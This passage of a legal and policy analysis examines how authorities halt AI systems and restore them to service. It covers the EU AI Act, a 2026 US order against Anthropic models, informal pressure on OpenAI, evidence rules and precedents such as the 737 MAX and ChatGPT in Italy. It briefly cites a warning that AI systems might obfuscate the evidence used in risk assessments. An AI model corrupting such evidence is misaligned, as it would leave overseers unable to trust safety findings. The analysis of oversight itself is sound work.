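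The rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Before 2 December 2027, an authority cannot restrict a hiring program for failing the high-risk requirements. Even after these dates, a type of system already lawfully on the market can keep a grace period until its developer significantly changes the design.

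For now, national authorities can use the procedure mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. A system that breaches the transparency rules must also present a risk, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024). Two new bans will apply from 2 December 2026 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. Cases under these bans will have the shorter limits of 30 and 60 days.

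The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose developer built the underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own regulators. A chatbot that Anthropic builds on its own model would normally be one of these systems. A national authority that thinks such a chatbot is dangerous would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. This delays both the response to a dangerous system and the correction of a mistake.

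The AI Office must also respect Article 18 in these cases. But the rule on confirmation by silence refers to measures by an authority "of another Member State", which the AI Office is not. If the AI Office withdraws a chatbot, it must inform the national authority that asked it to act, but the recitals do not mention any right to object. The most widely used AI systems will therefore probably get less outside review than a small company's hiring program.

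The Commission's powers over models are equally new. PPC Land reported that enforcement would begin in August 2026 for newer models and in August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. The implementing rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, would count as newer models.

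No provisional measure under Article 79 or interim measure against a general-purpose model seems to have been made public yet. Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT relied on data protection law. The ordinary objection period for a measure notified on 2 August, the first possible day, would end only on 2 November, so the lack of completed cases is weak evidence of how well the procedure works.

### How long a mistaken suspension could last

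The June 2026 dates can serve as a test, although Article 79 did not yet apply and the AI Office would now probably handle a product like Fable 5. Suppose that a national authority had wrongly taken a provisional measure on 12 June and that the Commission and the other countries had received the notification that day. If the authority did not correct its own mistake, the dates would have been:

| What happens next | Ordinary case | Banned practice |
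|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | Confirmed after 12 September, with no date for lifting it | Confirmed after 12 July, with no date for lifting it |
| Somebody objects and the Commission decides in time | Decision by 12 December, then withdrawal | Decision by 11 August, then withdrawal |
| Somebody objects and the Commission misses its deadline | No date | No date |

A mistaken measure could remain in force for six months even if another country objected and the Commission met its deadline. That is about ten times as long as the suspension of Fable 5. If keeping a safe model off the market costs $100 million a month, the mistake would cost about $600 million before the member state had to do anything. The cost might be lower if the system stayed available in the rest of the EU.

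The shorter limits for banned practices cut this delay to about two months. They also give other authorities only 30 days to investigate, so a measure is more likely to be confirmed because none of them objects in time. A developer accused of a more serious breach can therefore get a faster decision but has less time to find an authority willing to object.

The authority's own review under Article 18 could end a mistaken measure much sooner, but the authority would have to admit its own error. A developer could also ask a court to suspend the measure in the meantime, though it would have to start the case itself.

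Legislators could shorten the longest delays with two changes to Article 81. They could let an operator's objection start the Commission's review, even if the operator has obeyed the first order. They could also make a national measure lapse if the Commission missed its deadline, unless the Commission decided in writing that the danger continued. Almost every operator would object if it could, so the Commission would need more staff or a quick way to reject weak cases.

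## Evidence, secrecy and the choice of reviewer

The European Commission can judge a national measure only on the evidence it can obtain from the authority and the operator, and every other reviewer has the same problem. A short deadline helps little if officials never recorded their reasons, or if somebody deleted the logs before the reviewer asked for them. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model, and the authority may hold intelligence that it won't show to anyone outside government.

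### The first hours

A reviewer first needs a written order that identifies the system and version, states what must stop and for whom, and gives the reasons and supporting evidence. Officials who know enough to halt a product can usually write this in a page or two, so urgency rarely justifies omitting it.

If officials give their reasons only after acting, outsiders cannot tell which reasons they had at the time. Kessler told Congress that the June order rested on the government's own evaluation, but the letter to Anthropic contained no evaluation, so outsiders cannot check what existed on 12 June. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. If the agency gave none, a court may have to send the matter back for an explanation while the system stays offline.

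The reviewer also needs the system as it was when it stopped. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, a company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry "as soon as practicable". The company would then confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. This verification would not cover whether the order was justified. The bill sets no period for keeping the material, and it doesn't require the government to preserve the tests or reports that led to the order.

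Weights and telemetry might not have been enough to settle the June dispute. A reviewer would also have needed the classifiers used with Fable 5 and their settings as they were on 12 June, along with Amazon's prompts and the resulting answers. The bill may cover the classifiers, because they are AI models themselves, but it does not clearly cover the settings or the prompts.

China already requires providers of human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, to preserve records in some emergencies. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and "store the relevant records", in the translation that Perez reproduces. The article does not define the relevant records or set a period for keeping them. The duty applies only to threats that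 the provider discovers, and Article 30, which lets regulators order a service to stop, does not repeat it.

Perez considers Article 24 the only provision now in force that partly solves the preservation problem. The EU AI Act comes closer to solving it than he acknowledges. After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Developers and deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But the Commission has six months from notification to decide a disputed case, so a company might lawfully delete logs of the original incident before the decision unless somebody had asked for them.

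The record of what an AI agent did is usually split between firms because, as Perez points out, the agent's program and the model it uses ordinarily run on different firms' servers. A duty that binds only the model's developer could therefore fail to cover the log showing what the agent did to a customer's database. He also recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot change or delete them, which companies have to arrange before an emergency.

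### Informal requests

On 25 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

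OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, although it said this was not its preferred way to release models. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear each customer first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the limited launch reached around 20 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found it unclear what criteria those organisations had to meet.

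CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide launch. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

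On the official's account, the government had made no reviewable decision, so there was no order to petition against and no date from which a deadline could run. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 but was not among the 20 would have had trouble finding anyone to hold responsible, since the government claimed to have left the choice to OpenAI and OpenAI was doing what the government had asked.

Perez traces the government's influence here to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor. But OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic's best models go off the market because of a single letter. HSF Kramer describes the government's approach as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

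US courts can treat an informal request as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, even though the commission could not punish anyone itself. But a developer that wants good relations with the government is unlikely to sue over a two-week delay, and if its customers sued, they would find it harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts lost because they could not tie the platforms' decisions closely enough to the government. Both cases concerned free speech, and it is uncertain how far they apply to the release of an AI model.

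Informality had advantages with GPT-5.6. The restriction ended sooner than the one on Fable 5, and because the model was new, no customer lost a tool it already relied on. But officials can use the same method to halt a system already in service. An Anthropic source describes officials demanding this by phone on 12 June, hours before the letter arrived. If Anthropic had obeyed at once, the Commerce Department might never have sent the letter, leaving even less in writing to challenge.

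A legislature could require officials who ask a company to halt or withhold a model to confirm the request in writing, with reasons, within a day. The legislature could also give the company the same right of review as it would have against an order. The company could ignore a request that nobody confirmed. Some officials would respond by issuing formal orders more often, but a company can at least challenge those.

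### What each side knows

The company that develops an AI model knows the most about it but also has a strong interest in keeping it in operation. Perez calls this the "epistemic conundrum of AI." The company also designs the tests and interprets the results. Airlines depend on manufacturers for information too, but they have their own engineers, and independent investigators can check what the manufacturer tells them. A hospital usually cannot inspect an AI model it uses, although the hospital's records may show failures that the developer's tests missed.

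The developer's evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to obfuscate evidence. Anthropic responds by demanding very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a higher standard does little against a system that can corrupt the evidence. A reviewer should at least prefer raw logs and tests that outsiders can repeat to a summary that the model may have helped to write.

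The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security compel testimony and documents by subpoena. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which weakens the argument that handing it over would expose trade secrets. The Act would not give companies a matching right to see the government's evidence.

### *Ralls*: access to unclassified evidence

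The leading US case on disclosure began in March 2012, when the Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks, objected to the deal. That September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had made its case to the committee but was never shown the evidence against it.

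In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process (Henderson, 2014). According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the government had to notify the company of the action, give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the President's decision and let it rebut that evidence. A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure.

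Before the 2014 ruling in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (CFIUS), the government typically shared no information about the basis for decisions in CFIUS cases, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm adds that the ruling does not require CFIUS to hand over classified material. The court applied a rule from cases about terrorist designations. One of these, from 2001, had already required notice and access to unclassified evidence, according to Midpage.

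If *Ralls* applied to an order like the one against Anthropic, the developer should receive the jailbreak report and any unclassified test results. In an emergency, it might receive them only after the halt. It probably would not see intelligence about a China-linked group using Mythos 5, and it would have little control over how much of the evidence the government classified.

*Ralls* also did not require the government's evidence to be strong. After listening to the company, the President could have reissued the order. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms endangered national security.

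### *Kadi II*: evidence for the reasons

EU judges have required more. The United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a terrorism list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. After he won his first case in 2008, the European Commission sent him the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and put him back on the EU's list.

In its second *Kadi* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) held that judges must check whether the reasons given for a measure have a sufficiently solid factual basis. If the affected person disputes the reasons, the authority must support them with evidence, and the person does not have to prove his innocence. The authority does not have to substantiate every reason, but it must substantiate at least one that would justify the measure by itself.

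In *Commission v. Kadi*, the court found most of the reasons against Kadi specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) notes that the Commission had only the UN summary. The Commission therefore could not have solved the problem by disclosing more.

The judgment also deals with secret evidence:

1. The authority may ask to withhold material from the affected person, but the judges must be able to see it.
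2. If they reject the need for secrecy and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they decide without it.
3. If they accept the need for secrecy, they can consider giving the person a summary. They must then decide whether the evidence should count for less because he could not answer it fully.

Under this approach, a judge reviewing the June order would have had to consider Mythos 5 separately. The government would probably have needed evidence of the suspected Chinese access to justify restricting Mythos 5.

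*Kadi II* is a much stronger check than *Ralls*, but it came late. The UN had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, nine months before the judgment and eleven years after the first freeze. Judges might also accept weaker evidence for a halt that has lasted only a few days.

### Closed hearings

Judges can also examine secret evidence in a closed hearing. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. Parliament created the role for immigration cases involving national security and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013.

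Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. Suppose an authority has secret evidence that a particular internet address used Mythos 5, and attributes the address to a China-linked group. Anthropic's engineers might recognise the address as one of their own testers', but the advocate could not ask them. Special advocates also find it hard to bring in their own experts. In 2011 a large group of them told the British government that the procedure was inherently unfair.

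In *AF* (2009), a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, Britain's highest court required the government to tell the suspect enough about the allegations that he could give his advocate useful instructions. A US appeals court took a similar approach in *Al Haramain* (2012), which concerned an Islamic charity's frozen assets. The court faulted the Treasury for failing to consider giving the charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see that evidence.

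A developer that works for the military may already employ engineers with clearances. They would often be more useful than a special advocate, because they could compare the secret evidence with the company's own logs. But they would need permission to use what they had read, and the government decides who gets a clearance. A small developer might have nobody who qualifies. Many AI cases would need less secrecy, since a developer has to know about a jailbreak to fix it.

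### Choosing the reviewer

| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing agency | Weak | Knows the intelligence; may have its own testers | Hours or days |
| Separate board | Good if members are hard to dismiss | Good if it has specialist staff | Days for a first ruling, about two months for a full decision |
| Court | Strongest | Limited, unless it appoints experts | Days for a temporary ruling, often many months for a final one |
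| Technical panel | Depends on members' ties to developers and government | Strongest on the model, weak on law and intelligence | Days, if it already has access |

These ratings are rough judgments. The issuing agency can correct an obvious mistake the same day and already has the secret evidence. But its officials would be reviewing their own decision, perhaps after defending it in public. The AI Kill Switch Act makes this worse by treating their silence as a refusal. Giving the case to a different official would help, but only a little if both report to the same Secretary. CAISI would have a similar problem if it reviewed the June order, because it belongs to the department that issued the order.

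The NTSB, which hears appeals against the FAA's certificate orders, shows how a separate board could work. It does not run the FAA or set FAA policy, and the FAA's findings of fact do not bind it. It also investigates accidents, so its staff understand aircraft. But its independence has limits, since President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A new board for AI might have little to do, because emergency orders against AI models are still rare. A list of qualified people whom an existing tribunal could call at short notice would be cheaper.

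Federal judges have life tenure and don't need a security clearance to read classified evidence. They are the best reviewers of whether an agency had the legal power to act, but most know little about testing AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act also sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, which is an awkward court for disputes about facts. As an appeals court, it normally works from a written record and does not hear witnesses, and the bill does not require the Secretary to compile such a record. A trial judge could hear both sides' engineers and appoint a neutral expert.

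A technical panel would be best at answering narrow questions, such as whether cheaper models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. The EU AI Act has a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. Perez notes that the panel cannot compel access or require anyone to act on its findings. It would need both powers to serve as a reviewer. Even with them, it would have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

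A good arrangement would combine these reviewers. The panel could report on the technical facts within a few days, a separate board could then decide whether to keep the order, and courts could hear questions of law. The board should come before the courts because it can examine the facts closely while the order still matters. This would be slower than asking the Secretary to reconsider, but the halt would stay in place during the review.

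### Embedded evaluators

A technical panel that first sees a model on the day of an emergency may need weeks to understand it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that leading AI companies host independent evaluators with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it.

Embedded evaluators would already know how the model and its safeguards work. Within hours, they could secure copies of the logs and repeat a disputed test. They could also tell a reviewer whether the developer had left out unfavourable results, which is very hard for outsiders to discover.

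However, the evaluators should be witnesses, not judges. An evaluator who had raised no objection before the release would be reviewing a decision that reflected on their own work. Daily contact with the company could also make evaluators too sympathetic to it, and they would usually know nothing about the authority's intelligence. Perez adds that the promised access is voluntary and depends on contracts. He wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the supervising authority.

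The law would also have to let reviewers use the evaluators' findings. Connecticut plans a pilot scheme from 2027 to 2030 in which it may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. According to Perez, the resulting evidence is admissible only in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage. Neither side could rely on that evidence if the state took action against an AI system.

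### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It should rest on the authority, which chose to act before a hearing and knows its own reasons. *Kadi II* places it there, and so does aviation law, which requires the FAA to prove its allegations at the full NTSB hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act does not assign the burden or set a standard of proof. The Secretary only has to determine that a covered incident has occurred.

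The usual civil standard is that a claim is more likely true than not. For the danger itself, this can be too demanding. In the notation used earlier for expiry clauses, where *p* is the chance of danger, *H* the harm and *C* the monthly cost of halting a safe model, keeping the order in place has the lower expected cost if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With the earlier illustrative figures of $1 billion for *H* and $100 million for *C*, the order is worth keeping if the chance of danger exceeds about 9 percent. At 20 percent, restoring the model would cause an expected $200 million in harm, while keeping it offline would waste an expected $80 million. A reviewer who required the danger to be more likely than not would still restore the model.

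The civil standard is more suitable for the underlying facts. An authority should have to show that a jailbreak probably exists and probably gives users the abilities the authority claims. The reviewer can then decide whether those facts create a serious enough risk, even if a disaster remains unlikely. On the first day, reasonable grounds for believing the facts should be enough, because nobody will have had time to test them.

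The authority's task should become harder over time, partly because missing evidence becomes more informative. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous starts at 20 percent, and a test would detect 80 percent of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or just under 5 percent, which is below the 9 percent threshold, so the order should end. An authority that still has only its first-day suspicion after two months should have to explain why it has not run such a test.

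The threshold can also rise. If rivals release models with the same abilities, keeping one of them offline prevents much less harm. If that reduced *H* to $100 million, the threshold would be 50 percent, the same as the civil standard. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June when it reported that cheaper models found the same vulnerabilities. The threshold could fall if investigators discovered that the model was more dangerous than they had thought.

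A rule that gets stricter with time could reward a developer for obstructing the tests. If the developer refuses access to the model or deletes logs, the reviewer should be allowed to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the developer. An authority should not be able to rely on intelligence that it withholds even from a reviewer cleared to see it.

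## Correction, return to service and compensation

A halted system may need repair before it returns to service, and someone has to check that the repair works. If the order was a mistake, someone also has to correct the public record and decide who bears the losses. The return of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful standard for judging the few AI services that governments have stopped.

### The 737 MAX from grounding to return

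A careful return to service has six steps: diagnosis, repair, an independent check, staged reopening, monitoring, and another halt if the fault returns. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days later.

The diagnosis involved Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), they identified seven safety issues that contributed to the two crashes. The best known was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

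Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight-control computers at once. The FAA then tested how the new design handled failures, audited how Boeing had developed the code, and had crews from four airlines help assess pilots' workload. Certification flights followed in the summer of 2020. In September, FAA head Steve Dickson took the new pilot training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

For an independent check, the FAA set up a board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself, none of whom had taken part in the original certification. The FAA says it addressed all of the board's recommendations on the return to service before it lifted the order. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the pilot training, and the public could comment on the design changes. But the FAA, which had approved the faulty design, also made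 the final decision on the repaired one. Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service* (2020) reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing.

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the ban in stages. The ban ended immediately for newly certified aircraft and for foreign aircraft in US airspace, and two days later for the existing US fleet, when a binding repair directive took effect. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft in the existing fleet and train their pilots before flying passengers. The FAA also inspected every newly built aircraft in person.

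Other countries decided for themselves whether to clear the aircraft, as the FAA had anticipated in a statement quoted by FlightGlobal (2020). Europe's regulator cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023.

The repair directive also replaced the emergency order with an ordinary rule. Under US law, the FAA must begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately after issuing an emergency order, even if nobody petitions for one. But the law sets no deadline for completing the proceeding, and the FAA published its draft directive 512 days after the grounding. A similar duty for AI, with a deadline, would require the authority to decide whether the danger justified a permanent requirement.

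A later grounding of some 737 MAX aircraft shows that a renewed halt can be limited to a new problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection method 18 days later, which let airlines return each aircraft to service once it passed. Missing bolts, unrelated to MCAS, had caused the accident. The new order therefore covered only aircraft with that type of panel, and the FAA did not need to reopen its 2020 decision on the software.

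### ChatGPT's return in Italy

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order provisionally restricting OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy (Garante, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

The order was then reviewed automatically. Under the Garante's internal rules, an urgent measure by its president loses its effect retroactively unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April. The president is one of the board's four members, so the review was not very independent, but it required his colleagues to take responsibility for the order within days.

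OpenAI also got something close to a prompt post-action hearing. Its managers met the board by video on 5 April, and the company asked for the order's revocation in letters over the next two days. On 11 April the board set out nine measures in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April to restore the service:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models;
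- let people in Italy object to that use of their data;
- let them have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they registered or returned;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users object to such training if it relied on "legitimate interest" instead;
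- ask users their age and exclude those who said they were minors.

The restriction would be suspended automatically once OpenAI had met these seven conditions. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023), 29 days after the order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the form for opting out of training was open to all European users, which went further than the Garante had required.

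OpenAI had to report its compliance to the Garante, and no outside body certified it. That was reasonable for most of the conditions, because anyone could check the website for the notice and forms. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes a page explaining the use of personal data to people who had never used ChatGPT. The age check was weaker because it relied on the age users entered.

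The two remaining measures were due after the return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May. The Garante's investigation also continued, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports. In 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the campaign. An authority has less leverage over a developer once the service is back, so any condition essential to safety should be due before the return.

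### Cruise's driverless cars

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the accident that prompted the decision. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

The California DMV (2023) gave two main grounds for suspending Cruise: the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting someone, and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement when it met officials the day after the accident. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and acted 11 days later. It could probably have held a short hearing before acting, although it may have needed that time to investigate.

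Cruise could return to service only after showing that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the department had given Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement, would decide whether it was satisfied, and had set no time limit. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's director or a representative, but a request would not lift the suspension. The DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so the company could gather evidence of a repair without putting driverless cars back on the road.

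Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update within about two weeks, but the accusation of concealment was harder to resolve. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later announced a consent order over incomplete crash reports, two of which had omitted the dragging. A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise would therefore have needed approval from both state agencies to return fully to service in California.

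Cruise had also paused its fleet in other states, and it resumed driving there in stages. It started with humans at the wheel in April 2024 (Cruise, 2024). In May it began supervised autonomous driving in Phoenix, which it called "a critical validation phase" before any driverless service (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to service. General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024, 413 days after the suspension. There is no public sign that California had reinstated either driverless permit by then. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that the business had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and that GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was only one of the causes.

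### Grok and DeepSeek

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. Both acted because people were using Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices and found that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse.

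In mid-January X announced new limits on editing pictures of real people. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after its regulator said that X had put further safeguards in place. Indonesia did the same on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken, but Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again. Neither government seems to have published test results. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January could still get sexualised images of people they had described as unwilling, so X's changes had not fully fixed the problem.

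Italy's restriction on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, lasted much longer. The Garante ordered it on 30 January 2025 against the two companies that run the service (Garante, 2026). The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) still described the ban as "continuing".

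A procedure for return helps little if the developer does not want to take part, and DeepSeek's Italian users could not make the changes on the company's behalf. But they had a partial substitute, because the order concerned the companies' handling of personal data and DeepSeek had published its model's weights. An Italian firm could run the same model on its own servers.

| Case | Main conditions for return | Who accepted the repair | Days from order to return |
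|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Redesigned software, modified aircraft, pilot training | FAA, advised by outside experts | 616, to the lifting of the order |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Seven privacy and age measures | Garante, with a report from OpenAI | 29 |
| Cruise, California | Correction of the faults to the DMV's satisfaction | Nobody | No driverless return; owner withdrew after 413 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Compliance with data protection law | Nobody | Still restricted in March 2026, after more than 400 |
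| Grok, Indonesia | Written commitments from X | Communications ministry | 22 |
| Grok, Malaysia | Further safeguards | Communications regulator | 12 |

The fast returns, like that of Fable 5 in 2026, involved developers who wanted to resume service and could change their safeguards or websites without training a new model. But the speed of a return is a poor measure of its quality. Italy set conditions specific enough for outsiders to check, while Grok came back sooner on assurances that were much harder to verify.

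### Restarting a software service

The FAA tied the 737 MAX's return to a particular design. An AI authority also needs to specify exactly what may return, because a developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. The specification should cover the model version, its standing instructions, the classifiers around it, and any tools it can use.

If the order was a mistake, the same version can normally return to service. After a repair, the developer may restore the old model with new safeguards or replace it with a different one. Either can cause problems for deployers. A hospital that tested the old version may have to repeat its tests, and a stricter classifier may refuse requests that its doctors need. The authority should say which later changes require new approval. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes, but changes to the part that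 failed should be reviewed.

Customers then need their access back. Their software usually connects with secret keys, which the developer may have cancelled during the halt. If the halt followed a break-in, restoring the old keys could let the intruder back in, so the developer should issue new ones after checking who holds them. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave an AI agent's activity running elsewhere. Restarting the service may also require action in several places, because the developer, the cloud host and the customer may each have to reopen their part.

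Reopening to a small group first limits the damage if the repair has failed, but the group has to make enough requests to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The developer would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even that works only for faults that arise in ordinary use, since an attacker with a new jailbreak may wait until the service is open to everyone.

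Interrupted agent tasks need more care than interrupted conversations. If an agent is halted after sending a supplier $50,000 but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts the task. To prevent this, developers can give each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once, and have the agent check the bank's records before it continues. A person should also confirm that the task still makes sense, since the order may have been cancelled or the price may have changed during the halt.

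Halting a system or returning it to service does not undo what it has already done. Images made with Grok could continue to circulate after X changed its settings, and faulty code that an agent has added to a customer's product stays there until someone removes it. A return order should therefore specify who must find and correct these effects. The developer should do part of this work, because its logs may be the only way to identify everyone affected.

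### A repaired fault or a mistaken order

The FAA lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX because of the required repairs and did not suggest that the grounding had been wrong. If an AI system was safe all along, its developer needs a decision that withdraws the finding of danger as well as the restriction.

OpenAI asked Italy's Garante to revoke the emergency order, but the board only suspended it and reserved the right to take urgent action again. OpenAI had 60 days to challenge that April decision in court but apparently did not, so no judge reviewed the emergency order.

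A finding against an AI system can remain on the record after the system returns to service. It may then count against the developer in a later penalty case, discourage customers, and encourage authorities elsewhere to act. It also affects any claim for compensation. Many negotiated returns leave open whether the finding was correct, because the developer wants its product back and the authority does not want to admit a mistake. A reviewer could still decide this after the service has returned, when there is less hurry.

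If an order was wrong, the authority should annul it from its starting date, publish its reasons as prominently as it announced the halt, and notify everyone who received the original finding, such as foreign regulators, app stores and cloud hosts. EU law gives authorities some reason to be careful about what they announce, because a state may be liable for an official's public statements if people could reasonably take them for its official position. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *A.G.M.-COS.MET* (2007), after a Finnish official had publicly described an Italian company's vehicle lifts as dangerous.

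In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the 2024 decision to fine OpenAI because the company had by then established its European base in Ireland, and the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish authority. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken data protection law. A correction would therefore be misleading if it stated either that OpenAI had violated the law, as the Garante found, or that the court had cleared it.

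According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante took the decision off its website after the court suspended it. Removal stops people from relying on an annulled finding, but news reports of the finding remain, and readers can no longer check them against the original decision. It would be better to keep the decision online with a notice at the top explaining what the court annulled and why.

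Some findings also need separate corrections. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the video, that a poor internet connection may have interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. If a reviewer had accepted this account, the DMV should have amended its accusation of concealment, even though the cars still needed repair.

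### Who pays for a mistaken stop

In the United States, the developer and its customers usually bear the losses. They have two main ways to seek money from the federal government, and both are narrow.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. When a restriction leaves the owner in possession, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). They consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. Compensation for a temporary halt is hard to win. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

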